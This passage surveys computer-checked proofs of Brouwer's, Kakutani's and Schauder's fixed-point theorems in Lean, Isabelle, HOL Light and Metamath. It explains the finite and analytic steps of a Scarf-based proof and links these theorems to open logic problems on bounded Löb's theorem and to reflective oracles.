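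A logician can also contribute without learning any topology. In the 2026 invitation to mathematicians, Levine asks for logic and game theory to study cooperation. The open problem for logicians is a version of Löb's theorem with limited proof lengths. It asks how many symbols the shortest proof of P might need if a theory proves "if P has a proof, then P" in k symbols. An explicit bound would help determine how long a proof search two copies of FairBot need to cooperate. Levine suggests starting by programming the search in a weak theory for two particular agents and recording the shortest limit at which they cooperate.

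The same section of Levine's paper also suggests logical induction for agents that have not yet found a proof. It states the criterion but doesn't explain why prices that meet it exist, and a logician who wants to know why will need Brouwer's theorem.

### Computer-checked proofs

Logicians who want every step spelled out can read a formal proof of Brouwer's theorem. It is one of the theorems tracked by Freek Wiedijk's *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, all of which had been formalized by November 2026. Lean's *Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, an entry in a set of test problems for AI provers, reports proofs in Isabelle, HOL Light, Coq (now called Rocq) and Lean. The Isabelle proof, in *Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, is a translation of John Harrison's HOL Light proof. In a thread that began with Wheeler's *Reminder* (2020), Thomas Brendan Leahy announced Metamath proofs of the Poincaré–Miranda theorem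 and a "very restricted" version of Brouwer's.

Lean's main library, Mathlib, may still lack the theorem. The same Lean entry lists it as missing, and Lean's entry *Schauder fixed-point theorem* describes it as a contribution under review, with Sperner's lemma partly merged. Neither entry dates this information, and I could not confirm that Mathlib had accepted the contribution by November 2026.

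Brendan Seamas Murphy had already proved the theorem in Lean 3, an older version of the language, using homology, an algebraic method for detecting holes. In the 2024 discussion that metakuntyyy's *Brouwer's theorem* started, Murphy explained that the project was out of date with Mathlib by the time it was finished. It also included about ten thousand lines adapted from another project, and Mathlib had since rebuilt its own homological algebra. Two other participants recommended rewriting the proof, using the old one as a blueprint.

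A more recent proof suits logicians better because it keeps the finite part separate from the analysis. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (Lyu and Li, 2026) derives Brouwer's theorem and the existence of Nash equilibria in 4,768 lines from a counting theorem by Herbert Scarf that is related to Sperner's lemma. The proof uses the grid of points in a simplex with n coordinates where every coordinate is a multiple of 1/l, and labels each point with a coordinate that f does not lower. Scarf's theorem then gives a small group of grid points whose labels are exactly the coordinates in some set C. Within the group, each coordinate varies by less than 2(n + 1)/l, and coordinates outside C are below (n + 1)/l. With three coordinates and l = 1,000, these bounds are 0.008 and 0.004.

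Up to this point, the proof only requires counting and comparing finitely many things. The next step uses analysis, as l grows. There are finitely many possible sets C, so one of them occurs infinitely often. A subsequence of the corresponding groups then shrinks to a fixed point by compactness and continuity, much as in the proof from Sperner's lemma. Lyu and Li also wrote 80 questions to test language models on the role of each definition and lemma, and a student could use them too.

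Kakutani's theorem has had less attention. Lean's *Kakutani fixed-point theorem* lists it as missing from Mathlib, but harfe's *fixed-point-theorems-lean4* gives a complete Lean 4 proof outside Mathlib. It first proves Brouwer's theorem from a version of Sperner's lemma for cubes.

Between 26 May and 1 June 2026, four AI systems produced Lean proofs of Schauder's extension of Brouwer's theorem, according to Lean. The proofs don't automatically enter Mathlib, because Lean's benchmark requires only that a proof be correct, not that others can read or reuse it. Lean FRO's *Tau Ceti*, a library that AI systems write under human direction, is meant to contain reusable proofs, which Mathlib's contributors are free to adapt.

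Schauder's theorem is enough for an oracle that returns random samples of a machine's output. If we divide the k-th number in each list by 2ᵏ, the space of candidate oracles becomes a compact convex set in a normed space, where a sequence converges exactly when every coordinate does. For a reflective oracle, which compares probabilities with thresholds, we need a fixed-point theorem for correspondences in infinitely many dimensions. None of the formal proofs above covers that case, but we can build one on harfe's proof of Kakutani's theorem by using Glicksberg's reduction to finitely many dimensions.
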